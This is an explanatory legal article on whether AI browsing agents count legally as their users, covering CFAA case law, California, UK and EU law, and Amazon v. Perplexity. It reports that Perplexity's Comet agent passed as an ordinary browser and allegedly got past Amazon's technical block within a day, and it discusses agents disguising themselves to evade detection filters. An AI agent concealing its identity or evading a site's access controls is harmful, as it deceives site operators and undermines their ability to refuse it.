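# Should an AI agent browsing on a user's behalf count legally as that user?

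## What happens when an AI agent browses for someone?

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that carries out a task in several steps. Many now work on the web, where they open sites, read pages, fill in forms and press buttons to do things like book a table or renew a subscription, often inside the user's own account. Meta launched an agent called Muse in the United States in September 2026. *AI agent traffic is now a two-company town* (Rijo, 2026) reports that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set one up within about six weeks.

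Websites have had automated visitors since the 1990s, and most of the law about them developed around programs that copied pages in bulk for their operators. An AI agent sent to buy something is just as automated, but it acts for one person, who may have every right to use the site. US law has not settled whether to treat such a visit as that person's own, as the AI company's, or as a separate kind that the website may turn away. In August 2026, the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, whose territory includes California, became the first federal appeals court to rule on part of this question, in a dispute between Amazon and the AI company Perplexity.

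In law, an agent is a person or company with power to act for another, called the principal. Calling software an "AI agent" does not make it an agent in this legal sense.

### A kettle, bought from the user's own laptop

Suppose someone is logged in to their account at an online shop and tells an AI agent to order a steel kettle for $40. Four parties are involved. The user gives the task, the provider is the company that makes or runs the agent, and the site operator runs the shop. The fourth party is a network company that filters traffic on its way to the shop and can turn a request away before it reaches the shop's own computers. Cloudflare is the best-known of these companies. *Your site, your rules*, by Lee and Becker, reports that more than 20% of web domains sit behind it.

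With a local agent, every request to the shop comes from the user's own device. The browser asks the shop's server for a page and displays it. Software inside the browser then takes a screenshot, or reads the page's text, and sends it to the provider's servers along with the user's instruction. The AI model works out the next step, perhaps typing "steel kettle" into the search box, and sends that step back. The browser carries it out, which produces a new request to the shop, and the cycle repeats through the product page, the basket and the checkout until the order confirmation appears.

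Perplexity's Comet browser, the product in the Amazon case, works roughly like this. McSherry, Noble and Crocker (2026), in *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation*, stress that only the browser contacts the shop, never the provider's servers. Their brief argues for Perplexity's side, but the Ninth Circuit described the arrangement the same way, according to Wilson Sonsini's law firm alert, *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026).

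The shop receives a series of requests with a few labels attached. One is the IP address, the number to which the shop sends its reply, which here belongs to the user's home connection. Another is the user-agent string, a line of text that the visiting software sends to identify itself. "User agent" is an old web term for a browser, unrelated to AI. A local AI agent can send exactly the same string as the user's ordinary browser.

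When the user logged in last week, the shop sent the browser a session cookie, which contains a unique string of characters. The browser stored the cookie and returns it with each later request, so the shop recognizes the customer without asking for the password again. The cookie is good evidence that someone logged in on this browser at some point, but it is no evidence of who or what is clicking now.

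Because the address, the string and the cookie all match the user's, a shop can only try to detect an AI agent by the pace and manner of its clicks. An agent may move through a page in a rhythm that few shoppers have, or pause at every step while a screenshot travels to the provider and back. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (de Valois-Franklin, Bogdan and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which browsing agents could be told apart by their behavior. But *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (Pattison, Boulos and colleagues, 2026) notes that AI agents can avoid the patterns of mouse movement and scrolling that gave earlier bots away. Even where detection works, it yields only a probability, so a shop that acts on it will sometimes refuse a human customer who clicks in an unusual way.

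Websites could identify AI agents more simply if the agents labeled themselves. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Perplexity declined to use a user-agent string that would have let Amazon identify and block its assistant.

### The same kettle, bought from a data center

A remote agent uses a browser that runs on the provider's servers, so the user could give the instruction by phone and then switch the phone off. The agent still repeats the same loop of reading a page, deciding and clicking, but the shop receives the requests from the provider's servers instead of the user's device.

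The network address now belongs to the provider. The user-agent string may name the AI agent. Google documents one for agents hosted on its infrastructure that resembles an ordinary Chrome string but includes the name "Google-Agent". Anyone can copy such a string, however. HUMAN Security's *The 2026 State of AI Traffic & Cyberthreat Benchmark Report* (2026) found that a significant portion of requests bearing the names of ChatGPT, Mistral and Perplexity bots did not come from those companies' infrastructure. Google therefore also publishes the address ranges its agents use, so that sites can check requests against them. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Adds Google-Agent User Agent* (2026) reported that Google is also experimenting with cryptographically signed requests.

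The cookie that keeps a user logged in to a shop is stored on their laptop at home, so the agent's browser in a data center starts without it. The user has to log in again inside the remote browser, or hand over the password or a copy of the cookie. Either way, the shop sees a familiar account on an unfamiliar machine, as it would if someone had stolen the password. Sites have reason to be wary, since HUMAN Security counted an average of 402,000 attempts per client organization in 2025 to compromise accounts after login. According to its report, an AI agent moving quickly through products to the checkout could be a shopping assistant or a fraud operation, and the two behave identically.

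A remote agent whose provider openly identifies it is therefore easy to recognize and refuse. de Valois-Franklin and colleagues tried to measure how often sites refuse such agents. They sent two self-identifying probes, a simple program and an undisguised automated browser, to the home pages of 555 merchant sites. Neither probe could read the page at 105 of the sites (19%), and the share among retail sites was 29%. Three of the four large merchants they examined in full refused the probes on the pages with the actual offers. The probes bore the name of a little-known research operation, so Google's agent might well fare better. Still, an agent that openly identified itself while shopping for a kettle would have got no further than the home page at many shops.

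The shop itself may not have decided to refuse the agent. For domains that have joined since September 15, 2026, Cloudflare by default blocks bots in its "Agent" category on pages that display ads. Lee and Becker explain this default by saying that an ad is a sign that the site operator wanted a person to land on the page and see it. Site operators can change the setting.

### Crawlers, fetchers and agents with a login

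Most automated visitors to websites are not acting for a particular user. A crawler fetches many pages on its operator's initiative, to build a search index or collect text for training an AI model. A user-triggered fetcher retrieves a page when a user asks for something. Google's list of these fetchers includes a tool that reads web pages aloud and one that collects the pages a user has chosen as sources for a notebook. Google says these fetchers generally ignore robots.txt because a user requested the fetch. Site operators use that file to tell automated visitors which pages to avoid.

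The kettle agent goes further than either because it acts inside an account, where it can spend money and change records. Yet Google classes Google-Agent as a fetcher, along with the read-aloud tool. Cloudflare's "Agent" category likewise covers both fetchers that serve chatbots and AI agents that control a browser, although the company has a separate label, "Transact", for checkout actions.

*terms.txt* (Chowdhury, 2026), a proposal for machine-readable terms of access, instead separates an agent that fetches for a service, such as a search product assembling an answer, from one that fetches for a specific person. Chowdhury argues that the second should inherit that person's entitlements, such as a paid subscription. This classification includes a position on who has a right to what, but it also captures a difference that the broader categories miss. A program can read most of a shop's product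 pages without relying on anyone's rights, because they are open to anybody, whereas placing an order depends on the user's account.

### How much of this traffic there is

The widely quoted figures on automated traffic are of little use for estimating how often AI agents browse for people. The security company Imperva put automated clients above 53% of all requests across its customer base in 2025, and Cloudflare put them at 57.5% of requests for web pages in June 2026. Chowdhury points out that these figures measure different things and that neither isolates AI agents.

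Figures for user-triggered traffic come closer to measuring agent browsing. Cloudflare (2025) reported that "user action" crawling, its term for visits that a user's task triggers, grew more than 15-fold during 2025. According to Search Engine Journal, the curve closely followed ChatGPT-User, the program that opens pages when people ask ChatGPT questions. The figure therefore mostly describes fetchers like this one, and it measures growth rather than share of traffic.

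HUMAN Security found that AI agents made up 1.7% of AI-driven traffic in December 2025, after growing by 7,851% in a year from a very low base. Rijo reports that on the sites HUMAN protects, agent traffic in October 2026 was 2.6 times its September level and about eight times its August level, and that Muse alone sent 59% of the requests. *Half the AI bot traffic hammering your website comes from Meta* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that DataDome, another security company, measured a smaller rise of 41.5% over the third quarter.

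AI agents remain a small share of all visitors. Packer (2026), in *Only 1 in 500 Visitors Is an AI Agent (So Far)*, counted 9.8 million visitors over 30 days and classed 0.2% of them as AI agents, or roughly 1 in 300 once other bots are excluded. The data come from a detection service with a few dozen customers, and the agent count includes only AI agents that drive a full browser, not simple page fetches for a chatbot. Packer sells that service and has no obvious motive to understate the number. Even so, this count and others like it are probably too low, because a vendor can count only the AI agents it recognizes, and a local agent that passes for its user is counted as human.

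Estimates of how often agents reach a checkout differ widely. In HUMAN's October data, 85% of agent requests went to product and search pages and 1.9% went to checkout. Packer cites a figure from Microsoft's analytics service Clarity, which found that 25% of agent sessions reached a checkout. The samples differ, but much of the gap may come from counting requests in one case and sessions in the other. If buying a kettle takes twenty page requests and one of them is the checkout, the checkout rate for that errand is 5% by request and 100% by session.

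### Three questions about one kettle

Suppose the shop does not want AI agents, but the kettle arrives anyway. People who argue over whether the agent "was" the user tend to mean one of three things.

One question is whether the law should test the user's right of access or the AI provider's. The user may be allowed to shop at a site through their own account, while the shop may have sent the provider a letter telling it to stay away. Three kinds of law could support the shop's refusal. Under a statute such as the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the federal anti-hacking law of 1986, someone who enters a computer without authorization can be prosecuted, and can also be sued if the loss reaches $5,000. Under contract law, the shop can close the account or sue for breach of its terms of service, provided that someone agreed to them. Under tort law, usually trespass to chattels (interference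 with another's movable property, here the servers), the shop can seek damages or a court order if the visits harm the servers or threaten to.

The Ninth Circuit concluded that, under the CFAA, the user of a local agent accesses the shop's computers and the provider does not. If the agent orders four kettles instead of one, that conclusion doesn't settle whether the user owes $160, whether the provider must cover the difference, or whether the shop must take three kettles back. Those questions concern who answers for the act, which the court did not decide. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that the judges did not address whether Perplexity could avoid liability in other contexts, including tort claims. Pearl Cohen, another law firm, adds that the ruling does not restrict Amazon's ability to regulate access through its terms of service.

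A dispute can also arise over something less obvious than the four kettles, such as a page that listed a price of $40 when shipping brought the total to $52. When de Valois-Franklin and colleagues assessed 330 online stores, they could determine the full total from the published pages at 18 of them, though they had too little evidence to rank most of the stores. They also describe a hotel booking in which the only record of the terms displayed when the decision was made is the AI agent's own.

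The answers can also differ in the other direction. A court might hold that the visit was the provider's and that the provider had no right to be in the shop. The user, who asked for a kettle and received one, may still owe the $40.

Pattison and colleagues would give users a strong presumptive right to send an AI agent wherever they may go themselves, but would also have the agent disclose its purpose and the person behind it. Disclosure does not guarantee access, since Google-Agent identifies itself in its requests and a site can still refuse them. Disclosing the user is also separate from disclosing the software, because a cookie identifies only the account in use, while a user-agent string, if truthful, identifies only the software.

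With the local agent, the shop has only the cookie. Its records will show an order for four kettles placed through the customer's account from their home address. If the customer later blames the software, those records may contain nothing to support the claim.

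## When does US anti-hacking law forbid a visit to a website?

A shop that wants to keep the kettle agent out can turn to the CFAA, which Congress wrote to deal with computer break-ins. The first version, from 1984, covered only a narrow range of computers, such as those that held national security or financial data and those that the government ran. None of these were open to the public, as Judge Berzon explains in *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn* (2022), so anyone who used one needed permission. Congress added private computers in 1986 and, in 1996, extended the ban on unauthorized access to practically every computer with an internet connection. That includes web servers, whose owners mostly want strangers to visit, and courts are still working out what counts as breaking into one.

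### What the site operator has to prove

The provision that matters most for websites, section 1030(a)(2)(C), applies to anyone who intentionally "accesses a computer without authorization or exceeds authorized access" and gets information from a protected computer by doing so. A site operator who sues must prove each of these elements, plus a minimum loss.

Congress did not define "access", but the Supreme Court has given it the technical meaning of entering a computer system or a part of one, such as a folder or database. The access must be intentional and unauthorized. A visitor acts "without authorization" if they have no permission to enter the computer at all, and "exceeds authorized access" if they may enter but then obtain information they are not entitled to obtain. Congress defined only the second phrase, as Judge McKeown notes in *United States v. Nosal* (2016), and much of the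 litigation has been about the first.

A web shop can easily meet the requirements of information and a protected computer, because a product page is information and any server on the internet is a protected computer.

Loss is harder to prove. The site operator must show at least $5,000 of it within a single year. The treatise chapter *Civil Liability Under the CFAA* lists this as one of five factors that can support a civil suit, but others concern medical treatment, physical injury and public safety, which a shop could hardly claim over an ordinary purchase. Congress defined loss as any reasonable cost to a victim, including the cost of responding to an offense and assessing the damage, along with revenue lost through an interruption of service. In *Facebook, Inc. v. Steven Vachani* (2016), usually known as Power Ventures, the Ninth Circuit accepted staff time as loss because Facebook's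 employees had spent more than $5,000 worth of hours investigating and responding to the intrusion.

A plaintiff can still lose by failing to meet the $5,000 loss threshold. Schwarz's *Amazon-Perplexity dispute raises questions over AI agent liability* describes a suit in which the airline Ryanair accused Booking Holdings and affiliated travel sites of scraping the part of its website behind a login. A jury found Booking.com liable for access that others had carried out at its direction, but the verdict was overturned because Ryanair had not proved a loss of that size.

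The same words in section 1030(a)(2) also define a crime punishable by a fine or imprisonment, and for the basic offense a prosecutor does not have to show the loss. A judge who reads the words broadly in one company's suit against another therefore also widens what people can go to prison for. The Ninth Circuit has dealt with this by applying the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve doubts about a criminal statute in the defendant's favor.

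California's CDAFA is worded more broadly. *CA Penal Code § 502* (California Legislature, 2024) defines access to include entering a computer, instructing it, causing input to it or communicating with it. It is an offense to knowingly and without permission cause a computer to be accessed, or help provide a means of accessing it in violation of the statute. A provider whose AI model sends click instructions to a user's browser might be covered even if the provider's own servers never contact the shop. The computer's owner can sue over any damage or loss, with no $5,000 minimum, and the court may award attorney's fees. A first unpermitted access that causes no injury is punishable by a fine of up to $1,000, but taking or copying data can bring up to three years in custody.

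The CDAFA's broader wording has made less difference in practice than it might suggest. The Ninth Circuit has said that the CDAFA requires only knowing access, and that permission matters for what the visitor then does with the data. Yet in Power Ventures it reached the same result under the CDAFA and the federal statute. In Oracle v. Rimini Street (2018), Rimini, a support company, had used automated tools to download Oracle's materials for Oracle's licensees, although Oracle's terms prohibited the method. Wu's *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization* (2026) reports the court's holding that using a forbidden method to take data does not violate the CDAFA if the taking itself is generally permitted. In August 2026, the Ninth Circuit found Amazon's CDAFA claim against Perplexity unlikely to succeed for the same reasons as its federal claim, according to McCarthy's *Ninth Circuit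 Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026).

### Withdrawn permission and borrowed passwords

The Ninth Circuit developed its reading of "without authorization" in disputes between employers and departing staff. Christopher Brekka, the defendant in LVRC Holdings v. Brekka (2009), did internet marketing for a residential addiction treatment center. While employed there, he emailed confidential company documents to himself and his wife. He left after talks about part-ownership failed, and the company sued him under the CFAA for emailing the documents and for allegedly continuing to log in to an outside website that tracked the company's web traffic.

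Brekka won. The court took "authorization" in its dictionary sense, as permission granted by an authority, and held that an employee's authorization depends on what the employer does. Brekka had permission to use the computer when he sent the emails, so it didn't matter under the CFAA that he may have been planning to compete. Logging in after he left would have been unauthorized, because the company had by then withdrawn its permission, but it lacked the evidence that he had logged in.

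David Nosal's case tested both halves of that rule. Nosal was a regional director at the executive search firm Korn/Ferry who left to start a rival with several colleagues. Some of them first used their own passwords to download confidential lists of candidates from the firm's database, Searcher. In 2012 the Ninth Circuit held that this did not exceed authorized access, since the colleagues were allowed into the database and had only broken rules about how they could use its contents. The judges also worried that making it a crime to violate terms of service could criminalize a great deal of everyday behavior, because the terms are often vague, few people know what is in them, and site owners can change them without notice.

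The second decision, from 2016, concerned logins made after Korn/Ferry had canceled the group's passwords. On three occasions two of Nosal's associates borrowed the login of his former assistant, who had stayed at the firm at his request, and in one session they downloaded information on 2,400 executives. A jury convicted Nosal, the judge sentenced him to a year and a day in prison, and the Ninth Circuit upheld the convictions. McKeown wrote for the majority that "without authorization" means without permission, and that the permission had to come from Korn/Ferry. The assistant had a valid password but no authority to lend it to people whom the firm had shut out. The majority reasoned that if an insider's consent were enough, the CFAA would not cover hacking conspiracies that had inside help.

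Judge Reinhardt dissented, and critics warned that the ruling would make it a crime to share passwords at home. The majority answered that it would not, because the government had charged Nosal under section 1030(a)(4), which requires an intent to defraud. That offers little reassurance to anyone a site operator sues under section 1030(a)(2), which requires only intentional access.

In the original July 2016 opinion, which Proskauer's *CFAA Double Feature* (2016) quotes, the majority also distinguished Nosal's case from that of someone who asks a spouse to log in to their email and print a boarding pass. An AI agent resembles the spouse more than it resembles Nosal's associates, since the spouse runs an errand for the account holder. Nobody has told the spouse to keep out, and the majority did not discuss what would follow if the email company had. A week later, another panel of the same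 court decided a case very much like the one the majority left open.

### What Facebook's letter changed

Power Ventures ran Power.com, a website where people could see their contacts from several social networks on one page. In December 2008 it began a promotion that offered $100 to the first 100 people who brought in 100 new friends. Users who clicked a button marked "Yes, I do!" allowed Power to create an event, photo or status on their Facebook profiles, and in many cases Facebook's system then sent invitations. More than 60,000 promotional emails went out this way.

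Facebook found out on December 1 and sent Power a cease-and-desist letter the same day. It also blocked Power's IP address. Power's requests came from its own addresses, as a remote agent's would, so the block worked until Power switched addresses. The promotion continued until late January 2009.

The Ninth Circuit held that until Facebook's letter arrived, Power could reasonably think that the users' consent was permission enough. A user who clicked the button was like someone who lets a friend use their computer or log in to their email. After the letter, Power's access was without authorization, even if the users still consented. The judges compared Facebook to a bank. Someone who wants to borrow jewelry from a friend's safe deposit box needs the friend's key, but if he arrives with a shotgun and the bank throws him out, having the key does not entitle him to come back. Power needed permission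 both from the users, who controlled their own data, and from Facebook, which stored that data on its servers.

The shotgun makes the analogy more persuasive than the rule behind it. Any bank would eject an armed visitor, but the holding did not require Facebook to have a good reason for ejecting Power. On the court's reasoning, a bank could also have banned the friend's messenger just because it disliked him.

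The court limited its rule. Breaking a website's terms of use is not a violation "without more", and Facebook's letter counted because it was addressed to Power and plainly told it to stay out. Evading an IP block is not enough by itself either, since a blocked user may not know about the block or may assume that a roommate caused it. The judges left open what happens if a site's standard terms automatically revoke permission from anyone who breaks them. The facts were also unusually damaging to Power, which had admitted in the litigation that, after receiving notice, it used Facebook's data without permission. A provider that believed it was entitled to act for its users, and said so, would present a less one-sided case.

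### Gates up or down

Until 2021, other appeals courts defined exceeding authorized access more broadly than the Ninth Circuit did, and some treated an improper purpose as sufficient. The Supreme Court settled much of that disagreement in Van Buren v. United States. Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant, had searched a license plate database in return for money. His login was valid, but his department allowed him to use the database only for law enforcement.

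The Court held, six to three, that Van Buren had not violated the CFAA. The statute defines exceeding authorized access as obtaining information that a person is "not entitled so to obtain", and the parties disagreed about the word "so". The government took it to include the circumstances, which would make a search for a forbidden purpose unlawful. Van Buren took it to mean only "by using a computer that one is authorized to access", and the majority agreed with him. The Congressional Research Service's *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) repeats an example in which a person allowed into Folder Y commits no violation by opening it for a bad reason, but may commit one by opening Folder X, which is closed to them. Justice Thomas argued in dissent that, under property law, someone who may enter land for one purpose is trespassing if they use the entry for another.

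The majority described both halves of the statute as a "gates-up-or-down inquiry", meaning that a person either can or cannot enter a system, or a given part of it. Their purpose in entering is a matter for other law. The majority also worried that the government's reading would attach criminal penalties to a "breathtaking amount of commonplace computer activity", such as breaking a website's terms.

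But the Court did not say what counts as a gate. In its eighth footnote, it declined to decide whether only technical limits count or whether limits in "contracts or policies" count too. The law professor Kerr (2021), in *The Supreme Court Reins In the CFAA in Van Buren*, writes that this puzzled him at first, since the case was about whether a policy mattered. The ninth footnote, however, points toward authentication, which means checking whether a visitor's credentials let them in.

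The Congressional Research Service offers three readings of the eighth footnote. First, a written rule might count if it closes off a whole area instead of restricting a purpose. An employee who plays solitaire despite a business-use-only rule would then be safe, but one who opens a games folder that the employer had declared off limits might not be. Second, the test might be mainly technical, with written rules helping to show what a password was meant to restrict. Third, the Court may have wanted to leave room for earlier decisions, such as Power Ventures, in which a cease-and-desist letter ended someone's authorization.

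The first of these readings would let a site operator turn many rules of conduct into gates, or limits on access, by rewording them slightly. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, doubts that courts would allow this, noting that the Supreme Court rejected the government's similar attempt to recast a ban on using the database for private purposes as a limit on access. The American Constitution Society's *The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act After Van Buren* likewise expects courts to read the gate metaphor narrowly, but accepts that the status of cease-and-desist letters and terms of service is still uncertain. Kerr favors a test based on authentication but thinks the Court has left lower courts to separate real barriers from "speed bumps", partly based on how people commonly understand the technology.

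Van Buren also cast doubt on the way Facebook had met the $5,000 threshold. The Court read the statutory terms "damage" and "loss" as focused on the technological harms that intruders cause to computers and data, such as corrupted files. An AI agent that buys a kettle corrupts no data, so if the shop's only cost is the salary of the engineers who tried to detect and block the agent, the agent's provider can argue that the shop has suffered no loss in this sense. The argument could fail, because Van Buren was a criminal case in which nobody was claiming a loss, and the Court made the point to support its reading of a different clause.

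### Public pages have no gate

The dispute between hiQ and LinkedIn was about automated visits to pages that anyone can open. hiQ, a data analytics company, used bots to copy public LinkedIn profiles and sold employers predictions about which staff were likely to leave. LinkedIn had known about the business for some time, and its employees had spoken at hiQ's conferences. In May 2017 it sent hiQ a cease-and-desist letter that invoked the CFAA, about a month before LinkedIn's chief executive talked publicly about doing more with the same data. hiQ sued and obtained a preliminary injunction that stopped LinkedIn from blocking it.

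The Ninth Circuit upheld the injunction in 2019. The Supreme Court vacated that decision and told the court to reconsider it in light of Van Buren, and in April 2022 the Ninth Circuit reached the same conclusion. Judge Berzon distinguished three kinds of computer: those open to the general public, which require no permission; those that require authorization the visitor has; and those that require authorization the visitor lacks. Van Buren's test of whether the gates are up or down applies only to the last two, because a computer hosting public web pages "has erected no gates to lift or lower in the first place".

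Berzon relied partly on the ordinary meaning of the words. Saying that someone lacks authorization implies that people generally need it, whereas turning one person away from a place open to everyone else is more naturally called a ban. The statute's history also supported her, because members of Congress had repeatedly compared the conduct they wanted to punish to breaking and entering. On this view, LinkedIn's letter could not make hiQ's visits unauthorized, even though a very similar letter from Facebook had made Power's visits unauthorized, because Power, unlike hiQ, had gone behind a login.

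The court was ruling on a preliminary injunction, so it decided only that hiQ had raised "serious questions" about the CFAA. hiQ later lost to LinkedIn on contract grounds. Still, the court's reasoning is strong enough that using an AI agent to look up the price of a kettle on a public page probably carries little risk under the CFAA in the Ninth Circuit, even if the shop has told the agent's provider to stay away.

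### Who can close the gate behind a login?

The cases are much harder to reconcile once the agent enters the user's account. Van Buren and Power both used working credentials, but written instructions forbade what they did. The Supreme Court held that Van Buren did not break the anti-hacking law by violating his department's policy, while the Ninth Circuit held that Power did by disregarding Facebook's letter.

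One can reconcile the two results by separating rules about who may enter from rules about what they may do inside. Facebook had barred Power altogether, while the police department had let its sergeant in but limited what he could use his access for. The Ninth Circuit used this distinction in 2016 to explain why Power was in a weaker legal position than Nosal's colleagues had been when they used their own passwords. Under it, a site operator cannot make it a crime to break its rules of use, but it can bar a particular visitor, even one whom an account holder invited.

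When a site operator objects to an AI agent, it is unclear which kind of rule it has made. The shop is happy for the customer to log in and buy kettles, and objects only to the software. If the visit is the provider's, a letter to the provider looks like Facebook's letter to Power, because it excludes a particular company. If the visit is the user's, the same letter restricts which tools a welcome customer may use, which is close to the kind of rule Van Buren put outside the statute. Wu takes the second view, arguing that a user who may enter does not lose that right "by choosing the wrong instrument". The shop can reply that its password check was meant to admit the customer, who, like Facebook's users, cannot waive the site's objection to a third party.

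The letter's wording may also matter. Schwarz argues that Amazon told Perplexity in the letter to label its AI agent but did not ban the agent, which would make the demand a condition of use. The Ninth Circuit decided the Perplexity appeal without settling any of these questions, by first asking who had accessed Amazon's computers.

A shop's login also may not count as a gate. In *AI Agents and the CFAA*, a post published by Reason, Kerr reads Power Ventures and hiQ together to mean that a site operator's objections count only behind an authentication gate. But the gates in the earlier cases protected something private, such as personal messages or a police database. Many shops ask for an account for other reasons, such as to target ads, offer a discount or calculate shipping. Kerr considers it an open question whether a login used mainly to track customers creates a private space in the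 sense the courts meant.

If logins that anyone can create do not count as barriers under the CFAA, much of a shop's checkout is legally as open as its public pages, and a cease-and-desist letter from the shop has no effect under the Act at any point in the purchase. That would be a large change, because under current doctrine the result depends almost entirely on whether a page is behind a login. It is also unclear where the line would fall. Facebook had more than 130 million users at the time of Power's campaign, so having an account hardly showed special admission, yet the court still treated the pages behind the login as closed. A shop account usually contains a home address and past orders, which are private, but they are the details of the same user who sent the agent to use them. Counting every login as a barrier also has a drawback, since a site operator could then gain the legal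 power to exclude AI agents just by moving its prices behind a sign-in page.

### The United Kingdom and the European Union

Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 has no gate test. Under section 1, a person commits an offense by causing a computer to perform any function with intent to secure access to a program or data, if the access is unauthorized and the person knows it. Access is unauthorized if the person is not entitled to control that kind of access and lacks the consent of someone who is. A prosecutor does not have to prove that the person got past a password, obtained any information or caused any loss. A provider that had received a shop's letter would struggle to claim that it did not know its access was unauthorized. It would have to argue that the account holder was entitled to consent in the shop's place. The fact that its servers never contact the shop might help the provider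 less than in the United States, because making the user's browser perform a function could be enough. The Act creates only crimes, however, so the shop could not sue under it.

The European Union's Directive 2013/40 on attacks against information systems is narrower. Article 3 requires member states to punish intentional access without right when it is committed "by infringing a security measure", at least in cases that are not minor. The recitals add that breaking terms of service should not by itself lead to criminal liability. For the EU's common minimum, this largely answers the question that the US Supreme Court left open in its eighth footnote, although member states may adopt stricter laws. A local agent that works inside its user's valid session arguably infringes no security measure. An agent that disguises itself to get past a filter built to stop AI agents is in a weaker position,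 but the directive does not define "security measure", so it is unclear whether such a filter is one.

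## What did the courts decide in Amazon v. Perplexity?

Two courts have ruled on Amazon's attempt to keep Perplexity's shopping agent out of its store, and they reached opposite results largely because they focused on different questions. The district court asked whether Amazon had given permission. The Ninth Circuit decided that it was the shopper who had entered Amazon's computers, so it did not reach the question of permission.

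### From a request to a lawsuit

Perplexity's Comet is a web browser with an optional AI agent, the Assistant, that can shop for its user. Before Comet came out, Amazon told Perplexity that its AI products had no permission to use the Amazon store, and it repeated this once the Assistant began shopping there. According to Amazon's account in PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, Amazon explained that every AI agent had to act transparently in its store, and a Perplexity representative replied that Comet was not "agentic", although Perplexity's marketing said it was. Amazon put up a technical barrier in August 2025 and says that within a day Perplexity released a version of Comet that got past it. In September Amazon complained twice to Perplexity's chief executive, Aravind Srinivas.

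Amazon's lawyer followed with a formal letter on October 31, *Demand to Cease and Desist* (Kaba, 2025), accusing Perplexity of having "persistently refused to operate transparently" and telling it to stop using AI agents "or any other means to covertly intrude" into Amazon's websites. The word "covertly" gives some support to Schwarz's reading that Amazon wanted the AI agent labeled, not banned. But according to SCC Online's *AI assistant or user?* (2026), a detailed summary of the later appeal, Amazon stated that a label in the user-agent string would allow it to block the Assistant. Amazon could therefore have blocked the Assistant at once if Perplexity had met the demand for transparency.

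Amazon sued Perplexity in federal court in San Francisco on November 4 under the CFAA and the CDAFA. At the same time, it requested a preliminary injunction, an order that binds the defendant while the case continues. According to Insurance Journal (2025), Amazon also alleged in the complaint that Comet degraded the tailored shopping experience Amazon had built over decades. Perplexity called the legal threats bullying and said that Comet stores customers' credentials locally.

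### An injunction that never took effect

Judge Maxine Chesney granted the injunction on March 9, 2026. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) says her main reason was that Amazon had not authorized Perplexity's access, whatever the account holders had allowed. This is the rule of Power Ventures, in which Facebook's letter ended a company's permission to act inside accounts whose owners had invited it. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) notes that no court had applied that framework to AI agents before.

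Chesney thought the question was close, and her written order was short. McCarthy called the order "a shockingly poor effort" to work out how the CFAA applies to this technology. He mainly complained that it ignored what was new in the facts, which was software acting on its users' instructions.

The order covered any system in Comet that could act "autonomously or semi-autonomously" for a user, but only in the password-protected parts of Amazon's store. A plaintiff who wins a preliminary injunction usually has to post a bond to compensate the defendant if the order turns out to have been wrong. PPC Land's *Perplexity fights back* reports that Perplexity asked for a bond of $1 billion, based on its market valuation. Chesney refused because she had too little information to estimate what Perplexity would lose if it were shut out of only Amazon accounts.

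Perplexity appealed the next day. Before the order could take effect on March 17, the Ninth Circuit put it on hold for the length of the appeal, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026). Later headlines about the court "lifting" a ban are a little misleading, since the ban never took effect.

Ninth Circuit judges Milan Smith and Eric Tung and Arizona district judge John Hinderaker heard the appeal in Seattle on June 11. According to a report on Stockopedia, Tung suggested that the user could be seen as "giving the key to Perplexity", which then enters Amazon's computers, and said that much of the case depended on finding the proper analogy. His key resembles the safe deposit box analogy in Power Ventures, which would have favored Amazon. Hinderaker said that a law from 1986 was "not really built" to consider AI and asked, "Does an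 AI agent ever have intent?" *9th Circ. Fears Unknowns In Amazon's Fight With Perplexity AI* (Riley, 2026) reported that one of the judges also worried about the "unintended consequences" of upholding Chesney's order.

### How Comet works, according to the record

The deciding fact in the appeal was that Comet's Assistant is a local agent. It sends screenshots from the user's computer to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions back, but only the user's browser contacts Amazon. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026) quotes the panel's finding that the Assistant "cannot operate wholly independently", because it relies on the user for direction and on Perplexity's servers for instructions.

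The panel drew on a brief by McSherry and colleagues to describe this arrangement. They filed it on behalf of the EFF, the browser maker Mozilla, the AI research group EleutherAI and two other organizations. These groups took part as amici curiae ("friends of the court"), who are not parties to a case but want to inform the judges. According to EFF, the panel wrote that the brief's explanation "articulates the nature of the system most clearly".

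The judges took a decisive fact from a brief that argues for one side, but Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, notes that the panel found the brief's description consistent with what both companies had said about their systems. Nobody had tested the description at trial. Amazon had asked for the injunction at the start of the lawsuit, so the appeal went forward on an early record (ZwillGen, *Web Scraping Digest*, 2026).

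### Who entered Amazon's computers?

The Ninth Circuit ruled on August 4, in an opinion by Judge Smith. An appeals court gives a trial judge some latitude over an injunction. It asks whether the judge applied the right legal rule and, if so, whether the result was illogical, implausible or unsupported by the record. The panel held that Chesney had analyzed access incorrectly.

Perplexity had challenged every element of Amazon's CFAA claim, but the panel needed to address only the first, that Perplexity had intentionally accessed a computer. Following Van Buren, the panel took "access" to mean entry. Perplexity might have entered Amazon's system either with its own computers or through the Assistant. Comet's design ruled out the first way, because Perplexity "does not directly communicate with Amazon's servers".

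The CFAA punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer. The panel read that word to mean a person, citing an online dictionary and a statutory definition that covers individuals and companies. (The definition comes from the federal chapter on firearms, but the general statute that defines common terms uses nearly the same words, so the choice of definition makes little difference.) "However advanced the Assistant currently is," the panel wrote, "it is a tool". It therefore concluded that the user, not the Assistant, accessed Amazon, "with the help of the Assistant to carry out specific acts on Amazon.com", and that Perplexity did not access Amazon merely by receiving screenshots and sending back instructions.

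Even if the Assistant is only a tool, the point about "whoever" doesn't settle whose tool it was, because a company is also a person under the same definition. The user and Perplexity both direct it, since the user says what to buy and Perplexity's servers work out how to buy it. The panel distinguished them mainly because the user's machine contacted Amazon and Perplexity's did not.

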